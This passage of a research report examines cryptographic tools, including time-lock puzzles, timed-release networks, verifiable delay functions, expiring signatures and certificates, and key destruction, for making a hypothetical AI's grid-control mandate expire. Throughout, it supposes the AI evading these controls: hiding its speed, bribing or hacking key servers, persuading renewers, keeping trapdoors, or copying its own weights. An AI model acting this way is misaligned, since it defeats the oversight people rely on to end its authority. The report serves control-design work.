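In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest later explained how he chose t. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He expected computers to become 22 percent faster each year until 2012, a 13-fold gain, and 7.5 percent faster each year after that, for another fivefold gain. According to MIT News, he also assumed that the solver would switch to the fastest available computer every year.

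Bernard Fabrot solved the LCS35 puzzle on April 15, 2019. He had run an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary consumer processor, for three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, or three years and three months according to Rivest (2019), *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. On May 10 a collaboration called Cryptophage solved it after two months, using a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task. *Time-lock encryption* gives an estimate of about six days for a chip built solely for this job.

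Dividing the number of squarings by these times gives the approximate speeds:

| Machine | Time for the whole puzzle | Squarings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Computer of 1999, never replaced | 840 years | 3,000 |
| Consumer processor (Fabrot) | 3.25 to 3.5 years | 750,000 |
| FPGA (Cryptophage) | 2 months | 15 million |
| Purpose-built chip (estimate) | 6 days | 150 million |

Neither solver found a way around the squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that this part of the puzzle "remains unbroken". However, each squaring took much less time than he had predicted. His forecast allowed for computers to become about 65 times faster by 2034, but Fabrot's was already about 250 times faster than the 1999 estimate. Part of the gain came from replacing the Java program with a routine from GMP, a library for fast arithmetic on large numbers. In 2013, *Time-lock encryption* had erred in the other direction,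 suggesting that the puzzle would take far more than 35 years because processors' clock speeds had stopped rising.

The capsule opened 15 years early, but the forecast was further off than that suggests. Fabrot needed only about a tenth of the intended computing time, and he began more than 16 years after Rivest published the puzzle. The capsule would still have been closed if nobody had tried to solve it.

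Rivest then set a successor puzzle, CSAIL2019, with 2^56 squarings and a 3,072-bit modulus, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). He also invited solutions to "milestone" versions with fewer squarings, which would show how fast solvers had become. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, the full puzzle should last at least 15 years, until 2034. It has about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35. A purpose-built chip that solves LCS35 in six days would need about 15 years to do that many squarings, and the longer modulus would slow each one.

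For the grid, the difference in speed between machines is a bigger problem than the forecast. A puzzle that takes Fabrot's processor five years would take a purpose-built chip about nine days. Adding enough squarings to make the chip take five years would make Fabrot's processor take about 1,000 years, so no choice of t makes the secret open at about the same time for everyone.

The solver with the fastest machine reads the secret first and need not tell anyone. The AI could not solve the puzzle sooner by using more of its 100,000 chips, but it could with one very fast squaring circuit. *Time-lock encryption* reports a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for measuring the best available speed. Someone would lock the keys to large sums of money in several puzzles and see how soon solvers collected the money. The survey notes that this might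 not reveal a state's speed, because the state might not care about the money. It might also fail to reveal the speed of an AI that wanted to hide what it could do.

### What has to stay hard

Anyone who can find p and q from n can calculate φ(n) and use the sender's shortcut. In the toy example, factoring 253 into 11 and 23 takes a few seconds. No publicly known method can factor a 2,048-bit modulus on ordinary computers in a useful time. But a large enough quantum computer could factor n with Shor's algorithm, and the secret would then open almost immediately, however many squarings the sender had specified. A five-year lock therefore relies on nobody building such a machine within five years. That assumption is much riskier for a 50-year lock, such as the sealed diary that Rivest and colleagues give as an example.

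A sender who secretly keeps p and q can also open the puzzle at any time. If the AI generated the modulus for its own override key, or had access to the computer that did, the delay would apply to everyone except the AI.

There is also no proof that repeated squaring has to be done in sequence. Rivest and colleagues said only that they knew of no obvious way to parallelize it to a large degree. For many years nobody had another candidate. In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) built alternatives from a different family of cryptographic tools. Their constructions assume that some problems take many steps regardless of how many processors work on them. This assumption is modest, because no time-lock puzzle could exist without it.

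A time-lock puzzle can use hash functions instead of factoring. The sender hashes a random number, hashes the result, and repeats this for as long as the delay should last. The final hash becomes the encryption key. Shor's algorithm does not apply, and each hash requires the one before it. But the sender has no shortcut and must do all the hashing too.

The puzzle's creator can at least split the work among processors running in parallel, as *Time-lock encryption* proposes. To make a five-year lock, she gives 60 processors different random numbers and has each one hash its number repeatedly for a month, producing a chain of hashes. She then encrypts every starting number except the first, using the final hash of the previous chain as the key. She publishes the first starting number and the 59 encrypted ones. A solver with similar processors has to work through the chains in order, which takes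 60 months.

Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (2011) that if a puzzle is built from hash functions alone, the solver's delay cannot exceed the total work that the sender put in. The proof treats the hash function as an ideal random function and allows the solver any reasonable number of processors. The sender can finish sooner than the solver only by doing her work in parallel. A government could easily devote 60 processor-months to locking one important key, but it would still have to guess how fast the solver's hardware will be.

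### Servers that release keys on schedule

For precise timing, Rivest and colleagues recommended trusted agents instead of puzzles. Each agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. The sender splits her key into shares and asks each agent to encrypt one share with the secret it will publish at the chosen hour. Once those secrets are published, anyone can use them to decrypt the shares and reassemble the key. The sender can choose how many shares are needed, so that the key can be recovered even if some agents have disappeared. Agents don't have to store anything for individual users, and Rivest and colleagues thought such an agent could fit in a small tamper-proof device.

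A network of servers now runs a service much like this. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses the League of Entropy, a group of organisations whose drand software publishes a random value at fixed intervals. Each value is a digital signature on the number of the current round, and a set number of the servers must cooperate to produce it. Identity-based encryption lets the round number serve as a public key, with the signature as the matching decryption key. To lock a file until a certain date, the sender works out which round will fall on that date and encrypts the file to that round number. The servers need no information about the file. They sign every round on schedule regardless, and once they sign the chosen one, anyone who has the file can open it.

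This solves the two practical problems with puzzles that *ETHTID* (2021), a proposal for timed disclosure on the Ethereum network, identifies: the sender has to estimate the solving time, and the recipient has to do a long computation. It also removes the advantage of fast hardware.

This design requires trust in the servers instead of trust in a speed estimate. Suppose there are twelve servers and any seven can produce a signature. Seven dishonest operators could sign a future round today and read the file years early, without leaving any public trace. If six servers shut down permanently, nobody could ever open the file. A talk at NIST, the US standards institute, treated each server as potentially malicious, which is why the design requires several to cooperate. Docs.rs' *tlock*, the documentation for one version of the software, lists the continued honesty of the chosen network among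 its security assumptions and warns that the software has not been audited. The signatures also rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, so a large quantum computer would threaten them as well as the puzzles.

A five-year lock works only if the network survives for five years and its operators stay honest. During that time, the AI could look for ways to bribe, deceive or hack seven of them. Designers could make this harder by splitting the secret between two unrelated networks so that both have to release their part, but then the lock would stay closed if either network failed.

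### An override key for the public

A government could use such a network to make an override key public when the mandate ends. Each chip's security component would accept a stop order signed with this key. Before the mandate began, the government would encrypt the key so that nobody could decrypt it until the last day of the fifth year, and publish the encrypted file. From that day on, anyone could decrypt the key and order the chips to stop.

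A stop button depends on officials who may fail to press it. With this method, a newspaper, an opposition party or a neighbouring country's grid operator could use the public key instead. To prevent this by persuasion, the AI would have to win over nearly everyone, not just a few officials.

But a published key can stop the chips only if the security component holds the matching public key and controls the chip's power, and the AI's software can't change either. The order also has to reach the chips through a network that the AI manages. A socket on each machine that accepts the order directly would avoid the network, but someone would have to get into the data centres to use it. Someone also has to choose to send the order, so the mechanism is revocation rather than lapse by default, and it doesn't give the chips independence in the sense defined earlier.

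Rivest and colleagues also note that, in their trusted-agent scheme, nobody can tell before the release date whether the published material contains anything meaningful. The public might likewise wait five years for the file to open and find that it contained the wrong key, through error or fraud. Rivest and colleagues say that proving the contents in advance is possible in principle but difficult. A simpler precaution is to have several independent witnesses generate the key, test it on a spare chip and watch the encryption.

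Once the file is public, nobody can postpone the release. If parliament gave the AI a second five-year term, anyone could still shut it down at the end of the first. The people renewing the mandate could prevent this by installing a new public key on all 100,000 chips before the date. But the key would then have to be replaceable, and the AI could try to persuade those people to replace it for the wrong reasons. The designers have to choose between an override that nobody can cancel and one that adapts to a lawful extension.

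An early release would also be dangerous, because any vandal could then switch off the grid's controller. The designers could limit the damage by making the override hand control to the minimal, pre-approved program instead of cutting the power. With these precautions, the key could back up the 30-day licenses. If a few chips kept running because their timers had failed, people outside the government could stop them, unless the fault had also disabled the override.

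### Giving credentials back to people

Timed release can also return an account to people after an AI has had sole control of it. Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, designed an experiment with this feature in 2024. They wanted to prove that no human was secretly writing the posts of their agent, TEE_HEE, which had an account on X and could send and receive the cryptocurrency ether. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the agent's launch to October 29.

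According to Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the agent ran in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which isolates a program and its data even from the machine's administrator. The developers gave the program in the enclave the passwords to an email account and an X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then changed the account's password to one generated inside the enclave. It did the same with the X account, linked it to the email account, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that could let a person back in. It then obtained an access token that let the agent read, post and send direct messages.

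The enclave then issued a signed statement containing a hash of the software it was running and the name of the X account. Outsiders could confirm that the developers had locked themselves out by checking that the hash matched the published code.

Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account passwords in a log that the developers could read. This relied on a timer and ordinary code in the enclave, with no puzzle or outside network. The project's README, in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), requires the transfer of control to be "technically irreversible" but also lists the seven-day recovery period as a security feature. These are consistent only if "irreversible" means that no one can undo the transfer before the week is over. Nous Research described the release as a planned feature when it introduced the agent, so its account is evidence of how the handover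 was designed but doesn't show that it succeeded.

The AI's sole control had other limits. The developers could unplug the machine at any time. The language model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, which Nous Research said it trusted to handle the agent's queries faithfully. Anyone able to alter the model's replies could have influenced what the agent posted.

The agent would still have access after people regained theirs on the seventh day. Its access token would keep working until the developers repeated the program's own steps by logging in, revoking the token, changing the password and closing the open sessions. The released password also has to be the current one. The design helps with this because the token covers only reading, posting and messaging, and the fixed code around the agent handles the password. An AI with full control of an account could change the password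 on the sixth day and make the released copy useless.

Cryptocurrency is harder to hand back. *Time-lock encryption* describes how a bitcoin owner could give a friend a time-locked copy of his private key as insurance. If the owner is still free when the copy is about to open, he moves the coins to a new address, so the friend gets nothing. An AI that held a wallet could do the same to the people waiting for its key, unless the currency's own rules or a second required signature stopped it from moving the money in the meantime.

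A release from an enclave also depends on the hardware. Researchers have published laboratory attacks on enclaves that require physical access to the machine and could expose passwords before the release date. One targeted a test version of Flashbots' BuilderNet system. Flashbots replied that its threat model already included the attacks and that they did not affect its products.

Enclaves can also keep people out indefinitely. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, cites an experiment called Spore.fun as evidence that such agents already exist. It describes agents that have their own wallets and social accounts, pay for their own computing, and run where no human can reach in and stop them. An agent that returns its passwords after a week may differ from these by only a few lines of code, written before launch by people who wanted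 the release to happen.

In the grid case, timed release could support the handover to human dispatchers, who need working credentials for the control computers as soon as the chips stop. The designers could create separate accounts for the dispatchers and time the passwords to be released a week before the mandate ends, so that the dispatchers could test their access. The designers could also encrypt the passwords with keys that only the dispatchers hold, to keep them from becoming public. The control computers would have to block the AI from altering or deleting these accounts, and the AI's own credentials would still have to expire separately.

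Giving the dispatchers working accounts from the first day would be simpler. Delaying their access makes sense only if the government has a reason to keep them out, such as a fear that staff will interfere with the AI or that someone will steal the passwords. Nous Research and Teleport had such a reason, because their experiment was meant to prove that people could not interfere. A government that wants people to be able to take over the grid has much less reason to lock them out for five years.

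## Verifiable delay functions and signatures that go stale

A time-lock puzzle hides a secret behind a long computation. A verifiable delay function (VDF) uses the same kind of computation as evidence that time has passed. It takes many steps in sequence, but anyone can check the result quickly. The grid's designers could use a VDF to make sure at least a week passes between a request to renew the AI's mandate and the renewal itself. Cryptographers have also used VDFs to build signatures that go stale, meaning they stop being convincing after a delay. The AI could sign its orders with these signatures so that the orders expire too.

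### Three algorithms and three properties

*Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a lottery that takes its winning number from closing stock prices. A trader who can move a few prices in the last seconds of trading could work out which change would make his ticket win. If computing the number from the prices takes an hour, the market closes before he can find out. Repeated hashing would provide that delay, but anyone checking the draw would also need an hour.

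A VDF avoids this. Boneh and colleagues define it as three algorithms:

- *Setup* takes a security level and a number of steps, t, and produces public parameters for everyone to use.
- *Eval* takes an input x and, after t steps in sequence, produces an output y and usually a short proof π.
- *Verify* takes x, y and π and either accepts or rejects.

The algorithms must have three properties. The function must be sequential, so that even someone who has a great many processors and has studied the public parameters at length can't find y for a random x in significantly fewer than t steps. It must be efficiently verifiable, meaning the work of checking grows with the logarithm of t, so doubling the delay adds very little to it. It must also be unique, meaning nobody can find a second output that *Verify* accepts for the same x. Otherwise, whoever ran the lottery could choose among several valid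 draws.

Designers can easily achieve any two of these properties without the third. Repeated squaring, the computation behind time-lock puzzles, is sequential and gives a unique output, but the person who sets a puzzle checks the answer using the secret factors of the modulus. A VDF must let anyone check the answer for any input without knowing a secret.

### Wesolowski's proof

Benjamin Wesolowski found a way to do this for repeated squaring. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch (2024), in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, set out his method, in which a prover has squared x a total of T times modulo n and wants to convince a verifier that the result is right:

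1. The prover announces y, which she claims is x^(2^T) mod n.
2. The verifier picks a random prime number ℓ and sends it to her.
3. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, so that 2^T = qℓ + r. She sends back π = x^q mod n.
4. The verifier works out r for himself and accepts if π^ℓ × x^r mod n equals y.

An honest proof passes because π^ℓ × x^r is x^(qℓ + r), which is x^(2^T).

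The toy puzzle with n = 253 can serve as a check. Its T = 10 squarings took x = 2 to y = 71. Suppose the verifier picks the prime 7. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, the quotient is 146 and the remainder is 2. The prover sends π = 2^146 mod 253 = 31. The verifier calculates 31^7 mod 253 = 81 and multiplies it by 2^2 to get 324, which is 71 mod 253. This matches y, so the verifier accepts.

In a real case the prover can't write down the quotient, because with a trillion squarings it would have about a trillion binary digits. She does the long division one digit at a time and builds up π as she goes. She starts with π = 1 and a remainder of 1. At each of the T steps she squares π and doubles the remainder. If the remainder has reached ℓ, she subtracts ℓ from it and multiplies π by x. In the toy example π runs through

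1, 1, 2, 4, 16, 6, 36, 31, 151, 31

Computing the proof the simple way takes at least as long as the original squarings, but the prover can divide the work among processors. With s processors, the output and the proof together take about (1 + 1/s) times as long as the output alone. For 90 trillion squarings, the verifier needs only about 47 steps to find r and several hundred multiplications for each of the two powers.

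The toy prime, 7, is far too small for real use. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick it could skip the squarings. She could choose any proof, say π = 5, and announce y = 5^7 × 2^2 mod 253 = 45. The verifier's check would also give 45, and he would accept a false result. He must therefore pick the prime after she has committed to y, and from a set too large for her to guess his choice. The survey uses the first 2^λ primes, where λ is the security level, commonly 128.

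Most applications have no verifier available to choose the prime, so the prover derives it by hashing the input and the claimed output. This lets her try false outputs in private until one yields a convenient prime. The prime must therefore be drawn from a larger set, the first 2^(2λ) primes, and Boneh and colleagues describe an attack on implementations that keep the smaller set.

The survey's other method, by Krzysztof Pietrzak, has the prover reveal the number she reached halfway. The verifier then uses a random multiplier to combine the claims about the two halves into one claim of half the length. Both steps repeat until one squaring is left. For 2^40 squarings, the proof contains 40 numbers instead of Wesolowski's one, but producing it adds only about two parts in a million to the prover's time.

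Both proofs fail if the prover knows the factors of n, a trapdoor that would let her prove false results as well as take the puzzle-setter's shortcut. Designers can avoid this risk by replacing arithmetic modulo n with a class group, a mathematical structure that anyone can generate from public random numbers without creating secret factors. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) requires the builders of any deployment to explain why nobody kept such a trapdoor.

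### A minimum wait, never a maximum

A VDF proof shows that at least a certain time has passed since the input became known. In the grid case, the government could use this to impose a cooling-off period. A request to renew the AI's licenses would be published, and the next value from a public source of randomness, combined with a hash of the request, would become the VDF's input. The chips' security components would accept the renewal only with a proof that a week's worth of squarings had been performed on that input. If the AI announced an emergency and persuaded a quorum to sign immediately, the signatures would still have no effect for a week.

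The rule would need an exception for real emergencies, or the renewers would have to start early enough. With 30-day licenses, they could open each request on day 20 and have the proof ready on day 27.

The proof doesn't show that the week of computation was recent. The AI could finish the computation, keep the result for a year and then produce it, and every check would still pass, because a VDF proof never becomes false. And if nobody does the computation, nothing happens to the AI. A VDF can therefore delay a new grant of power but cannot end an existing one. The license timer causes the lapse, and the VDF only controls how soon people can restart the timer.

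The minimum delay in days depends on hardware, as it did for the puzzles. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations* states this as a conditional bound. If nobody can compute more than ρ steps per second, a delay of T steps takes at least T/ρ seconds. At the speeds estimated from Rivest's 35-year puzzle, a purpose-built chip could do a consumer processor's week of squarings in about 50 minutes. To guarantee a week against that chip, the designers would have to require about 90 trillion squarings. A government that owned only the consumer processor would then need almost four years to produce each proof, so it would have to buy the fast chip too.

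Some uses tolerate this uncertainty better than others. Boneh and colleagues note that in a lottery, a tenfold speed advantage may do no harm, because the organisers can lengthen the delay until even the fastest cheat finishes too late. The advantage is much more serious when a VDF is used to show how old a record is. Someone with hardware ten times faster could make a forged history look older than the real one after running it for just over a tenth of the real one's age. A cooling-off period is like the lottery, since too long a wait is only inconvenient. Using a VDF to date the AI's past orders would be more like proving the age of a record.

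The security component could also enforce the one-week delay without a VDF, by counting seven days on its own timer after it issues a nonce. This is simpler and doesn't depend on the speed of anyone's computer. The VDF's advantage is that a court or a newspaper could check the proof without trusting the chips. But they would learn only that the request was at least a week old, not whether anyone had published it at the start of that week.

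### Attacks on proposed delay functions

Designers have less experience with delay functions than with hashes or encryption. MinRoot, a candidate that the Ethereum project considered, repeatedly raised numbers to a fixed power modulo a 256-bit prime. It relied on the belief that extra processors could not speed up each round. At the CRYPTO conference in 2024, Alex Biryukov of the University of Luxembourg and six other cryptographers presented an attack that speeds up each round by using enough processors in parallel. Biryukov concluded that VDFs are "harder to design than thought". Ethereum had not deployed MinRoot, according to the university.

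*Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, posted on Ethereum's research forum, explains why the weakness could go unnoticed. Decades of work on hash functions and ciphers have produced design patterns and standard attacks for testing new proposals. Few of either exist for VDFs, and the older tools don't help, because a function can resist every known attack on hash functions and still have a shortcut. This is a worrying risk for an AI's mandate because the attack on MinRoot needs massive parallel computing, and an AI with 100,000 chips has more of that than almost anyone.

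Repeated squaring has had more scrutiny, but it is vulnerable to quantum computers, so researchers have looked for a replacement. *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* (Guan, Riazanov and Yuan, 2025) proves that nobody can build a VDF from an ideal hash function alone. "Ideal" means that the designer treats the hash as a sealed box that takes inputs and returns outputs. A design can get around the theorem by writing out the hash's internal steps and attaching a general-purpose proof that a computer carried them all out. Boneh and colleagues proposed such VDFs, but they estimated that generating the proof in the straightforward way takes more than 100,000 times as much work as the hashing.

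VDFs can also be built from lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The hardest lattice problems have no known fast solution on a quantum computer. *Papercraft* (Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) presents one such VDF. The proposal is recent, and MinRoot's history is a reason to wait before relying on it long term.

The grid may not need a full VDF. A lottery needs a unique output because people care which one it is, but a cooling-off period only needs an output that took a week to produce. Boneh and colleagues point out that hash functions are enough if uniqueness isn't required, and they cite existing constructions. A hash-based proof would avoid both the theorem of Guan and colleagues and the known quantum attacks on repeated squaring, although some machines would still compute it faster than others.

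### Signatures that anyone can forge later

An ordinary digital signature does not expire. If an AI signs an order to open a circuit breaker, the signature will still be mathematically valid in 20 years, long after the mandate has ended. *Short-lived ZK Proofs and Signatures* (Arun, Bonneau and Clark, 2022) describes signatures that become worthless after a delay because anyone can then forge them.

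"ZK" stands for zero-knowledge. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If the statement has the form "A or B", the proof doesn't reveal which half is true. An order to the grid might go as follows, with a VDF that takes at least an hour:

1. At noon, a public service such as the League of Entropy publishes a random value that nobody could have predicted.
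2. The AI writes an order to open a breaker and attaches a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I hold the AI's credential, or I have computed the VDF on the noon value." The proof is tied to the wording of the order, so nobody can move it to a different one.
3. The substation's computer receives the order at 12:01. Nobody can have finished an hour's computation on a value that is one minute old, so the second half of the statement must be false. The sender therefore holds the credential, and the computer opens the breaker.
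4. By half past one, people with fast machines may have finished the computation. They can now truthfully prove the same statement for any order they care to invent, without the credential.

From then on, the noon order is no evidence that the AI sent anything, because somebody could have forged it, whether or not anyone did.

The order is the same string of bits at 12:01 and at 1:30, so its value depends entirely on when the recipient first received it. A substation computer that finds an order in its queue at 1:30 can't determine whether the AI sent it an hour and a half ago or a stranger forged it in the last five minutes. The computer has to record when each order arrives, using a trusted clock, and refuse those that arrive too late.

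Investigators need these records too. Arun and colleagues list deniability among the features of their scheme, since a signer can later disown a message. That is useful in private correspondence, but after a blackout, a government would want to prove which orders the AI gave, and short-lived signatures would let anyone claim that the damaging ones were later forgeries. The substations could guard against this by having an independent service countersign their logs within the hour. The countersigned record would remain permanent evidence, and only copies of the order without such a record would go stale.

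Short-lived signatures make each order expire, but the AI keeps its credential and can sign a new order with the next random value. To make the mandate expire too, the designers could take the random values from the renewers instead of a public service. The renewers would publish a signed value each morning, and the substations would accept only orders tied to the latest one. If the renewers stopped publishing, the last value would go stale and the mandate would lapse by default, because the AI could no longer produce an order that anyone had reason to believe, even with its credential. However, the seven renewers would have to act every day, or leave the task to an automatic service that might keep publishing after they had changed their minds.

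The delay also has to account for forgers with different hardware. A forger with the fastest chip must need more than an hour, or he could send false orders that the substations would accept. If the designers set the delay by the estimated speed of a purpose-built squaring chip, someone with a consumer processor would need more than eight days to forge the same order. Between those times, whether the signature is still evidence of who sent the order depends on what hardware potential forgers own. The substations can avoid this problem by refusing orders more than an hour old, but then an ordinary signature with an expiry date would work nearly as well. The short-lived signature would still give careless recipients a reason to care about the date, because an old order could have come from anyone.

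### Certificates with an end date

Web browsers already reject expired credentials at very large scale. When someone visits a secure website, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. After the certificate's end date, browsers show a full-page warning instead of the site.

The industry is making these terms much shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), which brings together certificate authorities and browser makers, voted 29 to 0 for a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The ballot, set out in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), also shortens how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site's domain name.

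| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Hicks reports in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first reduction in the maximum certificate lifetime is already in effect. A thief who copies a site's private key on the day the site gets its certificate can impersonate the site for up to 398 days under the old limit and up to 47 under the final one, unless the certificate authority's revocation reaches browsers.

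Revocation often fails to reach browsers, which is the main argument for short certificate lifetimes. An authority can put a stolen certificate on a revocation list, but the browser has to fetch the list or query the authority about that certificate. If it gets no answer, it can either let the user through or block the site, which would turn every fault at the authority into an outage for its customers. Browsers have usually let the user through. An attacker who controls the victim's network can therefore use a revoked certificate by blocking the request. Blocking requests doesn't help him with an expired certificate, because the browser already has the expiry date.

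The Forum also wanted better security, more automation in certificate management and preparation for quantum computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Security certificate lifespans to be reduced to 47 days by 2029* (2025). Frequent renewal makes it easier to replace old cryptographic methods, because certificates that use them soon expire.

TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, abstained from the vote on shorter certificate lifetimes because it considered the last step, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes its warning that sites unable to automate their renewals might go back to unencrypted HTTP, for which browsers show a much milder warning than for an expired certificate. If expired credentials kept interrupting the AI's work on the grid, engineers at a substation might likewise switch off the date check to keep the power on, and the credentials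 would then never expire there.

The last column of the table may matter more for an AI's mandate than the lifetimes do. With a 47-day certificate and a ten-day limit on reusing old checks, the authority has to confirm who controls the domain for almost every certificate it issues, so a renewal requires fresh evidence that the holder is still entitled to it. A computer can supply that evidence automatically because control of a domain is a technical fact, but the grid's renewers have to judge whether people still want the AI in charge. If a program renewed the AI's credentials every 47 days as long as the AI could show that it was still running the grid, the mandate would continue by default, however short each certificate's lifetime was.

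The change on the web also required someone with power over the parties that check certificates. Ristić (2025) recounts in *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days* that certificate authorities refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily before 2020. Apple then imposed the 398-day limit on its own, and the authorities had to comply because so many people use its products. They offered little resistance to the later cut to 47 days. A government could similarly require every control computer on its grid to refuse credentials older than 30 days.

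### Credentials for AI agents

Developers have begun to put end dates on the permissions of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a shopper can sign a "mandate" that states what an agent may buy and when the permission expires. If the agent presents the mandate after that date, the seller or the payment company should refuse it. The shopper's signature prevents the agent from changing the date.

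The grid's control computers could treat the AI's orders the same way. Along with the chips' licenses, the renewers would issue a 30-day certificate for the AI's public key, and each control computer would check the certificate's dates before obeying an order. The control computers' clocks, like the chips' timers, would have to be ones that the AI can't slow or stop.

Even with correct clocks, these credentials limit the AI only through recipients who check them. An old substation computer may verify signatures but not expiry dates, and a technician may follow an emailed instruction because the last hundred were genuine. The grid operator can find the faulty computers by sending each one a harmless order signed with an expired test certificate and seeing which ones carry it out. It can't run that test on a foreign power exchange or on a cloud company that sells computing time to anyone who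 pays, and either could deal with the AI without knowing it ever had a mandate.

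## Key destruction and the problem of copies

An expired credential leaves the model intact. Operators can make the model unusable when its mandate ends by encrypting its weights and then destroying the key. This works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights or another copy of the key.

### Erasing 32 bytes instead of two terabytes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Overwriting a file of that size takes time and may leave fragments behind, because many drives have spare memory that the user's computer can't address. A draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive that holds 1,024 gigabytes but offers its user only 900. With cloud storage, the customer usually can't reach the physical drives.

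If the operators encrypted the weights before storing them, they need to erase only the 256-bit key. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It typically takes a fraction of a second, and it disables every copy encrypted under that key, including backups the operators have forgotten.

The draft recommends the method only under certain conditions:

- The owner encrypted all the data before storing any of it on the device.
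- The owner knows where the device keeps the key and can erase that location.
- The owner erases every copy of the key. If further "wrapping" keys encrypt the key itself, the owner can erase those too.
- The owner can identify and use the device's erase command.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erase when someone has backed up the key or left it with a third party, unless the organisation is very sure how those copies were handled. The final version, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2, 2025), clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. It also calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength and a detailed record of each erasure, according to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software.

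The grid's operators could easily fail the first condition. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and an unencrypted one from the final week would be almost as capable as the finished model. Encryption therefore has to begin before training does. The operators would also struggle to convince an outsider that they had destroyed the key. Destroying the key doesn't change the encrypted file, so an inspector has to rely on evidence of how the device created, stored and erased the key.

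Because the encrypted file survives, the erasure also lasts only as long as the encryption holds. A 256-bit key leaves a wide margin even against quantum computers, but the keys used to wrap it may not. If the operators wrapped it with RSA, a common public-key method, anyone who later broke RSA could use an old backup of the wrapped key to decrypt the weights. In his late 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the US government and eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to encryption that resists quantum computers. A mandate that begins before the operators switch could leave vulnerable backups behind.

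### Keeping the weights encrypted in use

In practice, a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, because fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, is far too slow for a large model. Operators therefore encrypt the weights in storage and in transit and decrypt them only inside a protected part of the hardware.

Nvidia has offered this protection, called confidential computing, on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation. It works much like the enclave that held TEE_HEE's passwords. A separate key server checks a signed statement of what software the machine is running and releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. The weights then travel encrypted to the chip, which decrypts them into memory that the host computer can't read.

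AI companies want such protection for customers' conversations and for model weights. OpenAI was testing a service in November 2026 that would hide customers' prompts and the model's replies from OpenAI itself during processing, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

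These systems mainly guard against thieves and curious administrators. In the grid case, the AI itself might try to copy the weights. A model has no direct access to its own weights as it runs, because a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic. But an AI that can change that program, or run its own code beside it, may be able to read them. The designers should therefore prevent changes to the program and run the AI's tools on other machines.

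### Destruction that needs no order

Destroying a key ordinarily requires someone to erase it, and that person might forget, refuse, or miss a copy. To make the key disappear by default, the designers could keep it only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Each chip's security component would hold the key there and cut power to that memory if no license arrived in time.

This arrangement also makes a missed renewal irreversible. The renewers can issue a new license the morning after one lapses by mistake, but they can't recover the key once every copy is gone, so the grid would permanently lose its controller. Memory can hold its contents briefly after losing power, especially when cold, so the component should overwrite the key before switching off.

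Keeping more copies protects against accidental loss but makes complete destruction harder. Suppose five custodians each have a 5 percent chance of losing the key early and a 1 percent chance of failing to destroy it on time, independently of one another. The chance that all five lose it is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. The chance that at least one copy survives the deadline is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent

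With one custodian, these chances would be 5 percent and 1 percent.

Radia Perlman, a computer scientist then at Sun Microsystems, addressed this conflict in *The Ephemerizer* (2005). Companies want backups of their files until a certain date and want every backup to become unreadable afterwards. Her solution gives the job of forgetting to a specialised server, the ephemerizer:

1. The ephemerizer creates a pair of keys for each future expiry date. It publishes the public key and keeps the private key to itself.
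2. The owner encrypts a file with a random key, K, then encrypts K with the public key for the chosen date.
3. To read the file before that date, the owner asks the ephemerizer to decrypt K. The owner can disguise the request so that the ephemerizer never learns K.
4. On the expiry date the ephemerizer deletes the private key. Nobody can then recover K from the backups, wherever they are.

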